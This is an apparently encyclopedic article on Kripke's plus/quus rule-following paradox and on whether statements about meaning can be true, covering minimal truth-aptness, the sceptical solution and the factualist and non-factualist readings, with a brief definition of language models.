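# Whether statements about meaning can be true, and what follows for the meaning of language model outputs

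## Statements about meaning and the problem of plus and quus

Almost anyone who can do sums would call the sentence "'+' means addition" true. Philosophers of language disagree about what its truth amounts to, and some deny that it is true at all. On one view, it states a fact, much as "Water boils at 100 degrees" does. On another, it does something else, such as offer a translation or endorse a way of using the sign. A small minority hold that it purports to state a fact where there is none, which would make it and every sentence like it false. The current form of the dispute dates from 1982, when the American philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein.

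The dispute now concerns machines as well as people. A language model is a computer program that predicts which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. Its makers adjust its numerical settings on a very large body of writing until it predicts well. Given an input, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text it produces is its output, which may well include the sentence "'+' means addition".

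### What a meaning ascription is about

A meaning ascription is a sentence that gives the meaning of an expression, a speaker's words or an utterance. "'+' means addition" is about a sign in a language, here the notation of school arithmetic. It doesn't cover other notations, such as the several programming languages in which "+" joins two strings of text. "Jones means addition by '+'" is about one person. It could be false even if the sentence about school arithmetic were true, because Jones could have learned the sign wrongly. Other ascriptions are about a single utterance. The word "bank" has two meanings in English, so to report what a particular remark about a bank meant, one has to know which meaning the word had in that remark.

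The verb "mean" also has a looser use that is easy to confuse with these. Kripke's example, in the University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan*, is a burglar who tells his partner that the cops are around the corner. His words mean that the police are nearby, but he meant, in the looser sense, to get across that the two of them should run. The word "corner" still doesn't mean *run*, either in English or as the burglar uses it.

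To say what a sign means, one has to talk about the sign, and in writing, quotation marks make this possible. A pupil who writes "2 + 2 = 4" uses the plus sign, while a teacher who writes "'+' is a small cross" mentions it. Without the marks, a sentence about a word often becomes absurd. "'Addition' has eight letters" is true, but "Addition has eight letters" attributes letters to an operation. The sentence "'+' means addition" mentions the sign and uses the word, so it can teach something to a person who knows the word but has never met the sign. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) noticed that a mentioned word can play an odd role. In the order "Pronounce the word 'the'", the second "the" is part of the sentence but also serves as a sample of the sound the hearer should make.

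He also noticed that such sentences explain little on their own. In his imaginary language, builders call for slabs and blocks and count with letters. If someone thinks "slab" means a block, it helps to tell them that the word signifies this object. The explanation works because they already know the rest of the word's use, for instance that a builder calls it out when he wants a slab brought to him.

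A meaning ascription is higher-order than the words it describes because it is about them, but it is also made of words. The sentence "'+' means addition" (A) has a meaning, which the sentence "A means that '+' means addition" (B) states. A third sentence can state the meaning of B, and so on without end. B looks uninformative when A is in English, but if A were in French, B would tell an English reader who knows no French what A means. "Means" is itself a word with a meaning, so a general account of what it is for words to mean something also covers the words used to state it, and doing badly on those words counts against it as a general account.

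Wittgenstein thought that we need no special higher language or discipline to talk about meaning. In section 121 of the *Investigations* he considers the idea that philosophy must become second-order when it discusses the word "philosophy". He replies that orthography, the study of spelling, deals with the word "orthography" without needing a second-order branch. That remark concerns the word "philosophy", but the section before it makes a similar point about all explanations of language, which have to be given in language that is already in full working order. Marshall, in *Meta-Philosophy and Definition by Example in the Philosophical Investigations*, takes section 121 to be about method. Philosophers can study "philosophy" as they study "mind" or "sentence", just as historians can write the history of history by their usual standards. Marshall adds that Wittgenstein hardly seems to follow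 his own advice, since his pronouncements on philosophy are sweeping and include little of the patient comparison of examples he gives to other words.

The comparison with spelling removes the worry that talk about meaning needs a special vantage point. It also implies that whatever applies to other statements applies to statements about meaning, just as a spelling manual that misspelled "orthography" would contain a spelling mistake.

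### Plus and quus

Kripke asked what makes it true that Jones means addition by '+'. He presented the argument that follows as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Frances notes in *Saul Kripke* that Kripke did not endorse it, so philosophers often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or "Kripkenstein".

Nobody has added more than finitely many numbers, so for each person there is some number larger than any they have added. Suppose that for Jones every number so far has been smaller than 57. Somebody now asks him for 68 + 57. He works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that, if he wants to go on using '+' as he always has, he should have answered 5. The sceptic's suggestion is that Jones has all along used the sign for a different function, quaddition, or "quus":

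x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Query | Answer if '+' means plus | Answer if '+' means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum Jones has done is like those in the upper three rows, where the columns agree, so his record fits both hypotheses equally well. Quaddition is a peculiar function, but course notes from the University of Notre Dame (2009) stress that it is exactly as well defined as addition. Jones also cannot reply that he settled this case in advance. Kripke observes, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he never gave himself an instruction about 68 + 57, only a finite number of examples.

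The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of the two numbers, which no one, including the sceptic, disputes. It is metalinguistically correct only if '+', as Jones uses it, stands for the function that yields sums, and this is the claim the sceptic attacks. He grants Jones a perfect memory and full access to every fact about his own mind and behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), this separates him from the familiar sceptic who doubts whether people can know things. If Jones has access to all these facts and still cannot find one that makes quus the wrong interpretation, the natural conclusion is that no such fact exists.

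Not everyone accepts that division. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen reports an exchange in which Alexander Miller defends the metaphysical reading and Hannah Ginsborg argues that the problem is fundamentally about knowledge. According to Ginsborg, the sceptic challenges Jones's knowledge that "125" is the right way to go on from his earlier answers, and a person who doesn't know how to go on with a sign doesn't understand it.

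Kripke's sceptic starts with past meaning because he could not state his doubt if he began by doubting what words mean now. But today's use will be past use tomorrow, and if no fact settled what Jones meant last week, it is hard to see what could settle what he means this week. The argument does not depend on arithmetic either. Verheggen repeats Kripke's case of a speaker who sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. Perhaps by "table" she has always meant *tabair*, which applies to chairs there and to tables anywhere else.

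The problem was inspired by a milder example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil has learned to continue a series by adding 2 and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. Asked to go further, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because one can make out any course of action to accord with the rule. He immediately adds that this rests on a misunderstanding, since there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it. Kripke's earliest critics thought he had neglected this second point, and Verheggen records that they rejected his reading almost unanimously. Many philosophers still concluded that the problem needed an answer, whether or not it was Wittgenstein's.

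### What an answer would have to do

The sceptic's question belongs to metasemantics, so a dictionary or textbook could not settle it. Semantics studies what expressions mean. A semantic theory of arithmetical notation assigns the addition function to '+' and derives from it what "68 + 57" stands for. Metasemantics studies what makes such an assignment right. Jones can know what '+' means without having any metasemantics, just as a shopkeeper can know that a banknote is worth ten pounds without knowing what makes printed paper worth anything. Frances's version of the question asks which facts about Jones, in his brain, his mind or his behaviour, determine that he expresses addition and not some other function. A problem in metasemantics can also become a problem for semantics, because if nothing makes any assignment right, semanticists have nothing to get right either.

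Kripke makes two demands on a candidate fact, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the constitution demand and the normativity demand. To meet the constitution demand, the fact must single out addition and exclude quaddition and every other rival. This is hard because addition has infinitely many correct answers. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that ordinary words raise the same difficulty. If somebody means *horse* by "horse", then the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, and to no cow anywhere. To meet the normativity demand, the fact must show why Jones is justified in answering 125, not just that he gives that answer or feels sure of it. Otherwise his answer is what Kripke calls an unjustified leap in the dark.

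Readers dispute how much the normativity demand adds. Some take it to require facts that place speakers under genuine obligations, and such facts would be strange. Boghossian takes it to require only that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, which is hard to deny. On his reading, the two demands are nearly the same, because a fact that singled out addition for every pair of numbers would already fix which answers are correct.

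Kripke goes through the candidates one at a time:

- Jones's past answers are finite in number and agree with quus as well as with plus.
- A rule he once gave himself, such as "put the two heaps together and count", moves the problem to "count", by which he may have meant *quount*, an operation that matches counting only in the cases he has met.
- Mathematical laws that hold for addition and fail for quaddition are no help, because Jones must state them in further signs that the sceptic can reinterpret.
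- A mental image fits more than one application, just as Wittgenstein's picture of a cube will fit a triangular prism under a suitable method of projection.
- Jones's dispositions, the answers he would give if asked, are finite too and include his mistakes.
- An adding machine is finite and can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what somebody intended it to compute.
- An abstract sense, of the kind the logician Gottlob Frege believed in, might fix addition all by itself, but something in Jones's finite mind would still have to connect him with that sense and not with another.
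- The simplicity of the addition hypothesis is a reason to prefer one account of a fact over another, and it does not supply the fact.
- A special inner feeling of meaning addition would contain no directions for answering 68 + 57.
- A primitive state of meaning addition, which consists in nothing more basic, may be impossible to refute, but Kripke calls the proposal desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite state could cover endlessly many cases.

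As Boghossian says, this is an argument by elimination, so it fails if it omits one candidate or wrongly rejects one. The rejection of the last candidate looks the weakest, because calling a state mysterious does not show that it doesn't exist. Boghossian himself ends up defending a view on which meaning is real and does not reduce to anything else. James Shaw, in Verheggen's summary, thinks Kripke's list leaves out one reply, which is that addition is simply the most regular continuation of the answers Jones and other calculators have given. Verheggen herself concludes that, after four decades of debate, the issues remain as unresolved as when Kripke raised them.

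### From words to thoughts

Even if the sign meant nothing until Jones attached a thought of addition to it, the sceptic can still ask what made that thought one of addition and not of quaddition. Jones never had 68 + 57 in mind, and whatever did pass through his mind is as finite as his written sums.

Boghossian argues that the sceptic must be right about both words and thoughts or about neither, whichever is explained in terms of the other. Followers of the British philosopher Paul Grice hold that words get their meaning from the thoughts and intentions of speakers, so a sceptical argument about words fails unless it also applies to thoughts. Followers of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explain thought as a kind of inner speech, so for them, if words have no meaning, thoughts have no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Donald Davidson's view that each depends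 on the other, which leads to the same conclusion.

Colin McGinn objected that the argument doesn't carry over from words to concepts. A person can use a word with a meaning other than the one originally intended, he said, but cannot do this with a concept, because it would then be a different concept. Boghossian replied that McGinn had mistaken the kind of correctness at issue. If Jones has a thought about green things, it is correct of some objects and incorrect of others at the moment he has it, whether or not he keeps the same meaning from one day to the next. The sceptic needs only that much to ask what makes it so. The reply seems right as far as it goes, although Boghossian's 1989 version assumes that thoughts are carried by something like words, which not every philosopher of mind will grant. A year later he made the point without that assumption, saying that the argument depends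 only on features of content and applies to anything that has content.

If the argument succeeds, no fact makes it true that Jones believes that 68 plus 57 is 125, or that he believes anything else. Kripke called this conclusion incredible and self-defeating. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed accepting that there are no such facts and explaining statements about what people mean by the circumstances in which a community considers it proper to assert them.

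## What it takes to be true or false, and whether statements about meaning qualify

Many readers take Kripke's proposal to deny that statements about meaning state facts. Under the proposal, though, people may still properly assert these statements, and a sentence that people may properly assert seems like one that can be true. Whether these readers are right depends on what a sentence must be like to be true or false, and on what we add when we call it true.

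### Truth and truth-aptness

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "7 is an even number" is truth-apt and false. "Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died" is truth-apt even though nobody will ever find out which it is. "Shut the door" is not truth-apt, because people can obey or ignore it but cannot discover that it is false. So a philosopher who denies that "'+' means addition" is true could mean that the sentence is false, like the one about 7, or that it is not truth-apt, like the order about the door.

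Discussions of truth itself usually begin with the disquotational schema:

"S" is true if and only if S.

Putting the same sentence in both places gives "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The schema gets its name because "is true" cancels the quotation marks. It also applies to meaning ascriptions, so the sentence "'+' means addition" is true if and only if '+' means addition.

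Nearly everyone accepts sentences of this form, apart from a few paradoxical cases. Deflationists hold that they tell us all there is to know about truth. Boyd (2017), in *Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein*, explains that on this view truth, unlike gravity or heat, has no nature to investigate, so all we can do is describe what the word "true" is for. One use is to commit ourselves to what other people believe without repeating it, as in "Everything the teacher said about fractions is true." Deflationists usually treat "it is a fact that" in the same way, so "It is a fact that snow is white" adds nothing to "Snow is white" except perhaps emphasis.

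Defenders of robust truth accept the schema too, but they think something explains why its instances hold. Their usual explanation is correspondence, the idea that a sentence is true because it matches a fact. Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, contains a strict version of this view, in which every statement corresponds to a possible fact and is true if that fact obtains and false if it doesn't.

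How much follows from Kripke's sceptical argument depends on which of these views is right. If "'+' means addition" must match a fact to be true, then anyone who agrees with the sceptic that there is no such fact must stop calling it true. For a deflationist, calling it true requires only asserting that '+' means addition. But the schema does not work for every string of words. "'Shut the door' is true if and only if shut the door" is ungrammatical, so deflationists still need to say which sentences can replace S.

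### Discipline and syntax

The British philosopher Crispin Wright gave a well-known answer in his book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Šumonja (2021), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, sets out the two conditions that philosophers have taken from it:

- **Discipline.** There are acknowledged standards for the proper and improper use of the sentences.
- **Syntax.** The sentences have the right grammar. People can negate them, put them after "if", and report that somebody believes them.

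The conditions are minimal because they concern only how people use the sentences, not facts or correspondence. They are conditions for being truth-apt (able to be true or false), not for being true, so "2 + 2 = 5" meets both.

| Words | Standards of use? | Right grammar? | Truth-apt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "'+' means addition" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Let's write a fugue" | Yes | No | No |
| "Hurrah" | Yes | No | No |
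| "The slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe" | No | Yes | No |

Statements about meaning meet the grammatical requirement, since "'+' doesn't mean addition", "If '+' means addition, then '68 + 57' stands for 125" and "Michael believes that '+' means addition" are all good English. There are also standards for using such statements. For example, a teacher would correct a pupil who said that '+' means division.

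The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Let's write a fugue", said by a speaker called Glenn. It would be improper for Glenn to say this with no plan to write a fugue, but the sentence's grammar keeps it from being true or false. "If let's write a fugue, we'll need paper" is not a sentence, and nobody can believe that let's write a fugue. Glenn's friend can reply "Let's not write a fugue", but that makes a rival proposal and doesn't call Glenn's false. Similarly, "Hurrah" is appropriate when the home side scores and badly out of order at a funeral, but it has no negation and cannot follow "if".

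The line from Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" has the opposite problem. Its grammar is perfect, so one can wonder whether the toves gyred or deny that they did. But it has no standard for what counts as a tove or as gyring. Carroll later had Humpty Dumpty explain some of the words to Alice, and if enough people adopted his definitions and corrected one another by them, the line could come to be true or false. That change would come entirely from the discipline, since the grammar would stay the same.

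### The worry about minimal standards

Moral philosophers ran into a difficulty with such lenient conditions before philosophers of language did. In the 1930s A. J. Ayer held that moral sentences express feelings and do not describe anything. Allan Gibbard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, remarks that if Ayer was right, "Being good is being pleasurable" amounts to a cheer for all and only what is pleasurable. Unlike the cheer, the sentence passes the grammatical test, and people have standards for using moral words. The sentence is therefore truth-apt by Wright's conditions, whether or not Ayer was right that it only expresses a feeling.

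James Dreier, an American philosopher, called this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Suppose that Ayer's successors accept that "Stealing is wrong" is truth-apt. They think stealing is wrong, so by the schema they can call the sentence true. If "it is a fact that" adds nothing, they can also say that it is a fact that stealing is wrong. They can also say that the sentence describes how things are and that people who accept it have a true belief. They then say everything that a believer in moral facts says, although they started out denying it. In Dreier's phrase, which Šumonja quotes, deflationism "sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts". We can then no longer use those concepts to distinguish stating a fact from doing something else.

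Boyd describes Simon Blackburn's proposal to draw the line by causal influence instead. When we talk about tables and chairs, we have to think of ourselves as causally influenced by them, and this is a reason to count such talk as describing them. The test is hard to apply to meaning ascriptions, because what Jones says and does influences what we say he means, but by the sceptic's argument none of it can be identified with his meaning addition. The test is also awkward for arithmetic. Numbers have no effects, but many people who are sure that 68 + 57 = 125 states a fact would not give that up for this reason.

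### Four views of meaning ascriptions

| View | What "'+' means addition" does | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust factualism | States a fact that consists in something about speakers, or is basic in its own right | Yes, because it matches that fact |
| Minimal factualism | States a fact, but only in the sense in which "it is a fact that" adds nothing | Yes, in the deflationary sense |
| Non-factualism | Has another job, such as expressing trust in a speaker | Not by matching a fact; some non-factualists allow it deflationary truth |
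| Error theory | Tries to state a fact | No |

Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, shows how easily the sceptic's argument leads to an error theory. He models the route on J. L. Mackie's 1977 argument about ethics, according to which moral sentences could be true only if there were reasons that bound everyone whatever they wanted. Mackie thought that there were no such reasons and concluded that all positive moral claims were false. The version for meaning goes as follows:

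1. "Jones means addition by '+'" is true if and only if some fact about Jones or his community makes sums the correct answers and tells him how he ought to use the sign.
2. There is no such fact.
3. So "Jones means addition by '+'" is false, and so is every other simple, positive meaning ascription.

The restriction to positive ascriptions matters because "Jones does not mean addition by '+'" and "Jones does not mean quaddition by '+'" would both be true.

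A robust factualist has to reject one of the premises, which Kripke calls giving a straight solution. The factualist can either find a fact the sceptic overlooked or make the first premise less demanding. Jerry Fodor took the second approach when he dropped the requirement that the fact tell Jones what he ought to do and looked for a fact that would settle which answers were correct. A sceptical solution accepts that no fact makes a meaning ascription true, and gives up the first premise's assumption that we explain what such a sentence means by saying what would make it true. Ayer's followers avoid Mackie's conclusion in ethics in the same way. But Guardo observes in *Meaning Relativism and Subjective Idealism* that to say that nothing makes meaning ascriptions true sounds self-refuting, and the error theory faces the same suspicion.

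### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke took the label from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who admitted that he could not justify reasoning from past to future and then explained why people keep doing it. Kripke's Wittgenstein likewise concedes that the sceptic's negative claims cannot be answered, but he adds that our ordinary practice does not need the justification the sceptic has shown to be impossible.

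Kripke reads the *Investigations* as changing how the meaning of a sentence is explained. On the older picture, which he associates with Frege and the *Tractatus*, the explanation states what must be the case for the sentence to be true. The new explanation states when people may appropriately assert the sentence (its assertibility conditions), when they may appropriately deny it, and what use it is to them to have a practice of asserting it under those conditions. Miller stresses that the change covers every kind of sentence, including those about weather and furniture, and that meaning ascriptions are just one more application.

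Before people say that Jones means addition by '+', they give him some sums. They are willing to say it if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers are not bizarre. An answer of 115 to 68 + 57 is wrong, but it suggests that he added the columns and forgot to carry the one, whereas an answer of 5 would be bizarre. Once others are satisfied that he has mastered the sign, they may also accept his sincere word that he is following the rule, without testing him again.

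The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the usefulness of this practice with a trip to buy five apples. Shoppers need to tell grocers whose inclinations match their own from grocers with quus-like inclinations. Suppose a café owner orders 68 apples for Monday and 57 for Tuesday, all in one delivery. An ordinary grocer sends 125, but one who uses quaddition sends 5 and sincerely believes he has filled the order. Saying that a grocer means addition by '+' tells other customers that they can rely on him. Miller adds that it is useful to know the same thing about anyone you lend money to.

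Kripke's Wittgenstein also reverses the usual order of explanation. On Kripke's account, people simply agree about sums, without hesitation, and this agreement entitles them to say of one another that they mean addition. No fact about what they mean explains the agreement, although it is natural to think that they agree because they all mean addition. Kripke treats "If Jones means addition by '+', he will answer 125" similarly. He takes its point to be closer to a warning that we will stop saying Jones means addition if he doesn't answer 125 in such cases. The sentence looks like "If the temperature falls below zero, the water will freeze", but it does not describe a state of Jones's mind that guarantees the answer.

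Kripke thought this story ruled out a private language because of the role it gives to other people. Miller explains the reasoning by imagining a Jones who has been alone all his life. Jones will be willing to say "I mean addition by '+'" whenever he feels confident about how to go on, and he will be willing to say "It seems to me that I mean addition by '+'" in exactly the same conditions. Nothing in his practice separates being right from seeming right to himself, so the idea of correctness doesn't apply. In a community, the conditions for the two statements differ, because Jones can be confident while everyone around him disagrees. Kripke allowed that a castaway on an island could follow rules, since we can take the castaway into our community and apply our tests to him. Miller is not sure that this settles the matter for someone who was never in a community.

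### What assertibility conditions are not

Kripke explicitly rejects summarising all this as the claim that the right answer to a sum is the one most people would give. That claim would state what makes an ascription true, so it would be another straight solution, with a community's dispositions in place of an individual's. The sceptic could then ask what makes it true that the whole community means addition and not some function that differs from it for numbers nobody has reached. According to Miller, several well-known commentators mistakenly read Kripke as offering this straight solution, including Donald Davidson, Paul Horwich and, in a 2016 book, Claudine Verheggen.

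An assertibility condition also differs from ordinary evidence, which justifies a statement because of its connection with what would make the statement true. Water running down a window justifies someone in saying that it is raining because rain causes water to run down windows. Jones's answer of 125 can't be evidence of this kind for a further fact that he means addition, because Kripke's Wittgenstein has agreed that there is no such fact. People are instead justified in calling him an adder based on his answers because the practice of doing so is useful.

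Barry Stroud, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, thought that conformity with the community was not enough to explain why people may say that Jones means addition by '+' and not multiplication, since Jones uses both '+' and '×' as his community does. Miller admits that Kripke's text does not answer this objection, and he offers his own answer. On his account, people may say that Jones means addition by '+' when he gives the answers the community gives when it is disposed to assert "'+' means addition". Those answers include 125 for 68 + 57. A community disposed to assert "'+' means multiplication" would answer 3876.

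The repair allows a speaker to mean something by a word that nobody else means by it, which Kripke's critics did not expect. Suppose that Jones applies "green" to six-sided honeycomb cells and floor tiles, whatever their colour. He uses the word as the community *would* if it were disposed to say "'green' means hexagonal". So people may assert that Jones means *hexagonal* by "green", although nobody else does. Davidson had criticised Kripke's Wittgenstein for requiring speakers to mean the same things by the same words, but if Miller is right there is no such requirement. Miller applies the account to Davidson's favourite example, Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, who praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means an arrangement of epithets. Her listeners can work out what she means and what she is likely to say next, and on Miller's account this is enough to let them ascribe to her a meaning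 that they don't give the words themselves.

Stroud objected, more basically, that a sentence with no truth conditions gives people nothing to assert. Miller replies that this assumes what is in dispute, since only someone who explains meaning by truth conditions will think such a sentence is empty. The reply is fair, but it commits Miller to explaining what it is to use a sentence assertively without mentioning what the sentence means. He borrows the idea from W. V. Quine and Davidson, who thought an observer could recognise that speakers assent to a sentence before knowing what it means.

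### Wilson's two conclusions

Does "Jones means addition by '+'" state a fact, once we have explained it in this way? For about a decade after Kripke's book appeared, commentators mostly thought that Kripke's Wittgenstein had to answer no. George Wilson challenged this in a series of papers that began in 1994. He argued that the sceptic's reasoning contains two conclusions and that Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts only one of them. Šumonja sets out the argument in a form simplified by Miller:

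- **Classical realism.** If Jones means something by a sentence, there is a possible fact that governs its correct use for him.
- **Grounding.** If a possible fact governs Jones's use of a sentence, then facts about Jones make it that possible fact and not another.
- **Basic sceptical conclusion.** No facts about Jones do this.
- **Radical sceptical conclusion.** Therefore no one ever means anything by a sentence.

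According to classical realism, the possible fact that snow is white governs the use of "Snow is white", and a speaker, Jones, uses the sentence correctly if that fact obtains. Under the grounding requirement, something about Jones must have attached his sentence to that possible fact and not to some quus-like alternative. The sceptic looks for something about Jones that did this and finds nothing.

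The sceptic accepts classical realism and so arrives at the radical conclusion. Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees that nothing about Jones does the attaching, but he calls the radical conclusion incredible. That conclusion follows from classical realism, grounding and the basic conclusion together. He accepts the last two, so he has to reject classical realism. The argument is valid, and it explains how he can agree with the sceptic and still think that people mean things by their words, which puzzles many readers of Kripke.

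The argument shows that if meaning ascriptions state facts, those facts are not of the kind that classical realism requires, but it doesn't yet show that they do state facts. Wilson suggested two ways to fill this gap. The first is to say that "Jones means addition by '+'" reports that Jones's use of the sign fits the standards by which his community judges such cases, and that he is sensitive to the sign's role in the community's other activities. The second is to say that the sentence states a fact simply because it meets the minimal conditions for truth-aptness. Wilson thought that Kripke's text pointed to the second view, but he preferred the first, more substantial one as an account of meaning.

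Miller's objection to the substantial version is hard to answer. If the community's standards govern how Jones should use '+', the sceptic can ask what makes it true that Jones is following those standards and not others that have agreed with them so far, and the whole argument starts again. Kripke also says that he is not looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for following a rule, and the substantial version comes close to offering some.

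### Factualists and non-factualists

Alex Byrne (1996) and Martin Kusch (2006) argue that Kripke's Wittgenstein is a factualist, relying on what he says about facts. He denies that there is a "superlative fact" about his mind that constitutes his meaning addition by "plus". But he also asks whether we cannot properly put "It is a fact that" in front of such a statement, and he says that to affirm that a statement is true is simply to affirm the statement. Byrne concludes that Kripke's Wittgenstein denies only the superlative fact. Kusch similarly takes the passages that seem to support non-factualism to deny only that meaning ascriptions have truth conditions of the kind in the *Tractatus*.

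Boyd thinks the remark about "It is a fact that" shows little. Nobody denies that Kripke's Wittgenstein is a factualist in that very limited sense, he says, and if Byrne has more in mind he does not say what it is. Boyd's own evidence is Kripke's warning against assimilating numerals to words such as "slab", which he takes to show that some sentences state facts and others do not. On Kripke's account no sentence has Tractarian truth conditions, so for Boyd there must be some further sense in which meaning ascriptions fail to state facts. However, he admits that Kripke's Wittgenstein has no theory of what it is to state a fact, and he does not provide one. Šumonja reads the warning as saying that agreement about what a speaker means comes about differently from agreement about where the slabs are, which is no reason to call it less factual. The passage fits both readings, so it does not show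 which is right.

Miller defends non-factualism by adding one premise to Wilson's argument:

1. Meaning ascriptions state facts if and only if classical realism is true.
2. Classical realism is false, for Wilson's reasons.
3. So meaning ascriptions do not state facts.

The argument depends on the added premise, which Miller supports by saying that an account of meaning counts as factualist only if it starts from the facts and uses them to explain people's judgements. A non-factualist account starts from the role of those judgements in people's lives and gets to their content afterwards. Kripke's Wittgenstein is clearly a non-factualist by this standard, since he begins with how people test and trust one another, as in dealings with a grocer. This also gives Miller an answer to Dreier, because factualists and non-factualists can use the same words about truth and still differ over whether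 to start from the facts or from the role of the judgements.

Šumonja points out a drawback of this test. The sceptical solution covers every sentence, so "The chair is wooden" doesn't get an explanation that starts from facts and truth conditions either. If lacking such an explanation makes a sentence non-factual, then no sentence states a fact, and meaning ascriptions are not special. Miller replies that non-factualism about meaning is deep because it comes directly from an argument about the nature of meaning, whereas non-factualism about chairs is a shallow consequence of that argument. Šumonja can't see why an argument that no sentence has a certain feature should support a deeper non-factualism about some sentences than about others. If it did, he adds, the difference in depth would itself be a fact about the meaning of ascriptions, which Miller cannot allow.

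How much the camps disagree also depends on the version of non-factualism. Wieczorkowski (2023), in *Non-Factualist Interpretation of the Skeptical Solution and the Self-Refutation Argument*, describes non-factualists as denying that meaning ascriptions have truth conditions of any sort, even deflationary ones. Miller's 2020 version is milder. He compares the sceptical solution to Blackburn's theory of ethics, which starts from attitudes and tries to justify calling moral sentences true. He hopes to conclude that "Jones means addition by '+'" is true if and only if Jones means addition by '+', which a minimal factualist would also accept.

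### Miller's objection to minimal factualism

Miller nevertheless thinks that minimal factualists beg the question against the sceptic. They argue that meaning ascriptions are disciplined, that they are therefore truth-apt, and that some of them therefore state facts. But meaning ascriptions are disciplined only if there are standards that sort their uses into proper and improper ones, and the sceptic's challenge was to say what fact about anyone makes one standard the one they follow. The first step of the argument therefore assumes an answer to that challenge. The syntax condition has the same fault, because a sentence is well formed only according to rules of grammar, and the challenge applies to those rules too.

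Miller also compares the minimal view to the claim that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, a claim Kripke dismissed as desperate. In both cases, Miller says, a philosopher who is asked to account for the facts just asserts that they exist.

In defence, Šumonja argues that Miller misunderstands the purpose of assertibility conditions, which is to describe what speakers do rather than prescribe it. Speakers answer without hesitation, mostly agree, ask one another for reasons when they disagree, and show trust in one another by ascribing meanings. Describing this practice requires no fact about Jones that links him to a standard, so the sceptic's demand for such a fact does not apply. As for grammar, Kripke treats it as a basic feature of our language that we apply "not" and "if" to some sentences and not to others, and he offers no deeper explanation.

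Kripke calls the primitive view desperate but, as Šumonja points out, Kripke also says that Wittgenstein may even accept it if it "is taken in an appropriate way". The charge was aimed at a state in Jones's mind that was supposed to guide him, and the minimal factualist's facts don't guide anybody. It is a fact that Jones means addition simply because he does, and people are entitled to say so because of how he handles sums, so the view involves no mysterious hidden mechanism.

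Much of this dispute depends on what "standards" means. If standards are rules that settle the right use of a sentence in every possible case, Miller is right, and no one can assume such rules exist until the sceptic has been answered. But the discipline condition seems to need only that people acknowledge some uses as proper and object to others, which they do, and the sceptic never denied it. Meaning ascriptions meet the condition on this reading, but it is weaker than it first looked, because people's objections so far cover only finitely many cases, and a quus-like standard would fit them all.

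Miller admits that his own reading faces much the same difficulty. Blackburn can build moral truth out of moral justification, because some moral attitudes are better justified than others and he can explain this without assuming moral facts. Miller's assertibility conditions, by contrast, are only the conditions in which people are disposed to utter a sentence, and a disposition is not a standard. Getting truth from dispositions alone looks to him like getting something from nothing, and he calls dispelling that impression the most pressing task for anyone who wants to develop the sceptical solution. If he is right, his objection does not favour non-factualism over minimal factualism, since both have to explain where correctness comes from.

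Wilson's other objection to the minimal view is close to Dreier's worry. If every meaningful declarative sentence states a fact, differences between uses of language disappear, and Wittgenstein thought overlooking such differences was a main source of philosophical confusion. Šumonja replies that deflationism leaves these differences intact. "The slab is heavy" and "Jones means addition by '+'" can both be true, even though people check the first by lifting the slab and the second by giving Jones sums to do. This seems right, because calling both sentences "true" doesn't show that they work alike.

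### How much agreement can explain

The minimal factualist holds that meaning ascriptions can be true but gives up on using their truth to explain why people speak as they do. Zalabardo (2024), in *The Meaning of Meaning Ascriptions*, tries to give up less. He agrees with Kripke that these sentences get their meaning from their assertibility conditions, but he thinks they can still represent the world. On his view, we can pick out the facts they represent by what logicians call definition by abstraction. Frege's standard example is the direction of a line. We can talk about directions once we know that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. Similarly, the assertibility conditions of meaning ascriptions settle when two expressions are synonymous, and meanings are what synonymous expressions share. Zalabardo argues that the sceptic's reasoning does not rule out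 such facts. His account depends heavily on whether the conditions settle synonymy in every case. If "plus" and "quus" give different answers only for sums nobody has ever calculated, it isn't obvious that people's practice will distinguish them.

Verheggen, whose collection contains Zalabardo's chapter, thinks Kripke stopped too early. Like Kripke's earliest critics, she believes Wittgenstein dissolved the paradox and did not need a sceptical solution. That leaves the new problem of how meaning can be tied to use and still be objective, and so in some sense independent of use. She thinks Wittgenstein's remarks about agreement are meant to help with this problem, whereas Kripke treats agreement as a brute fact.

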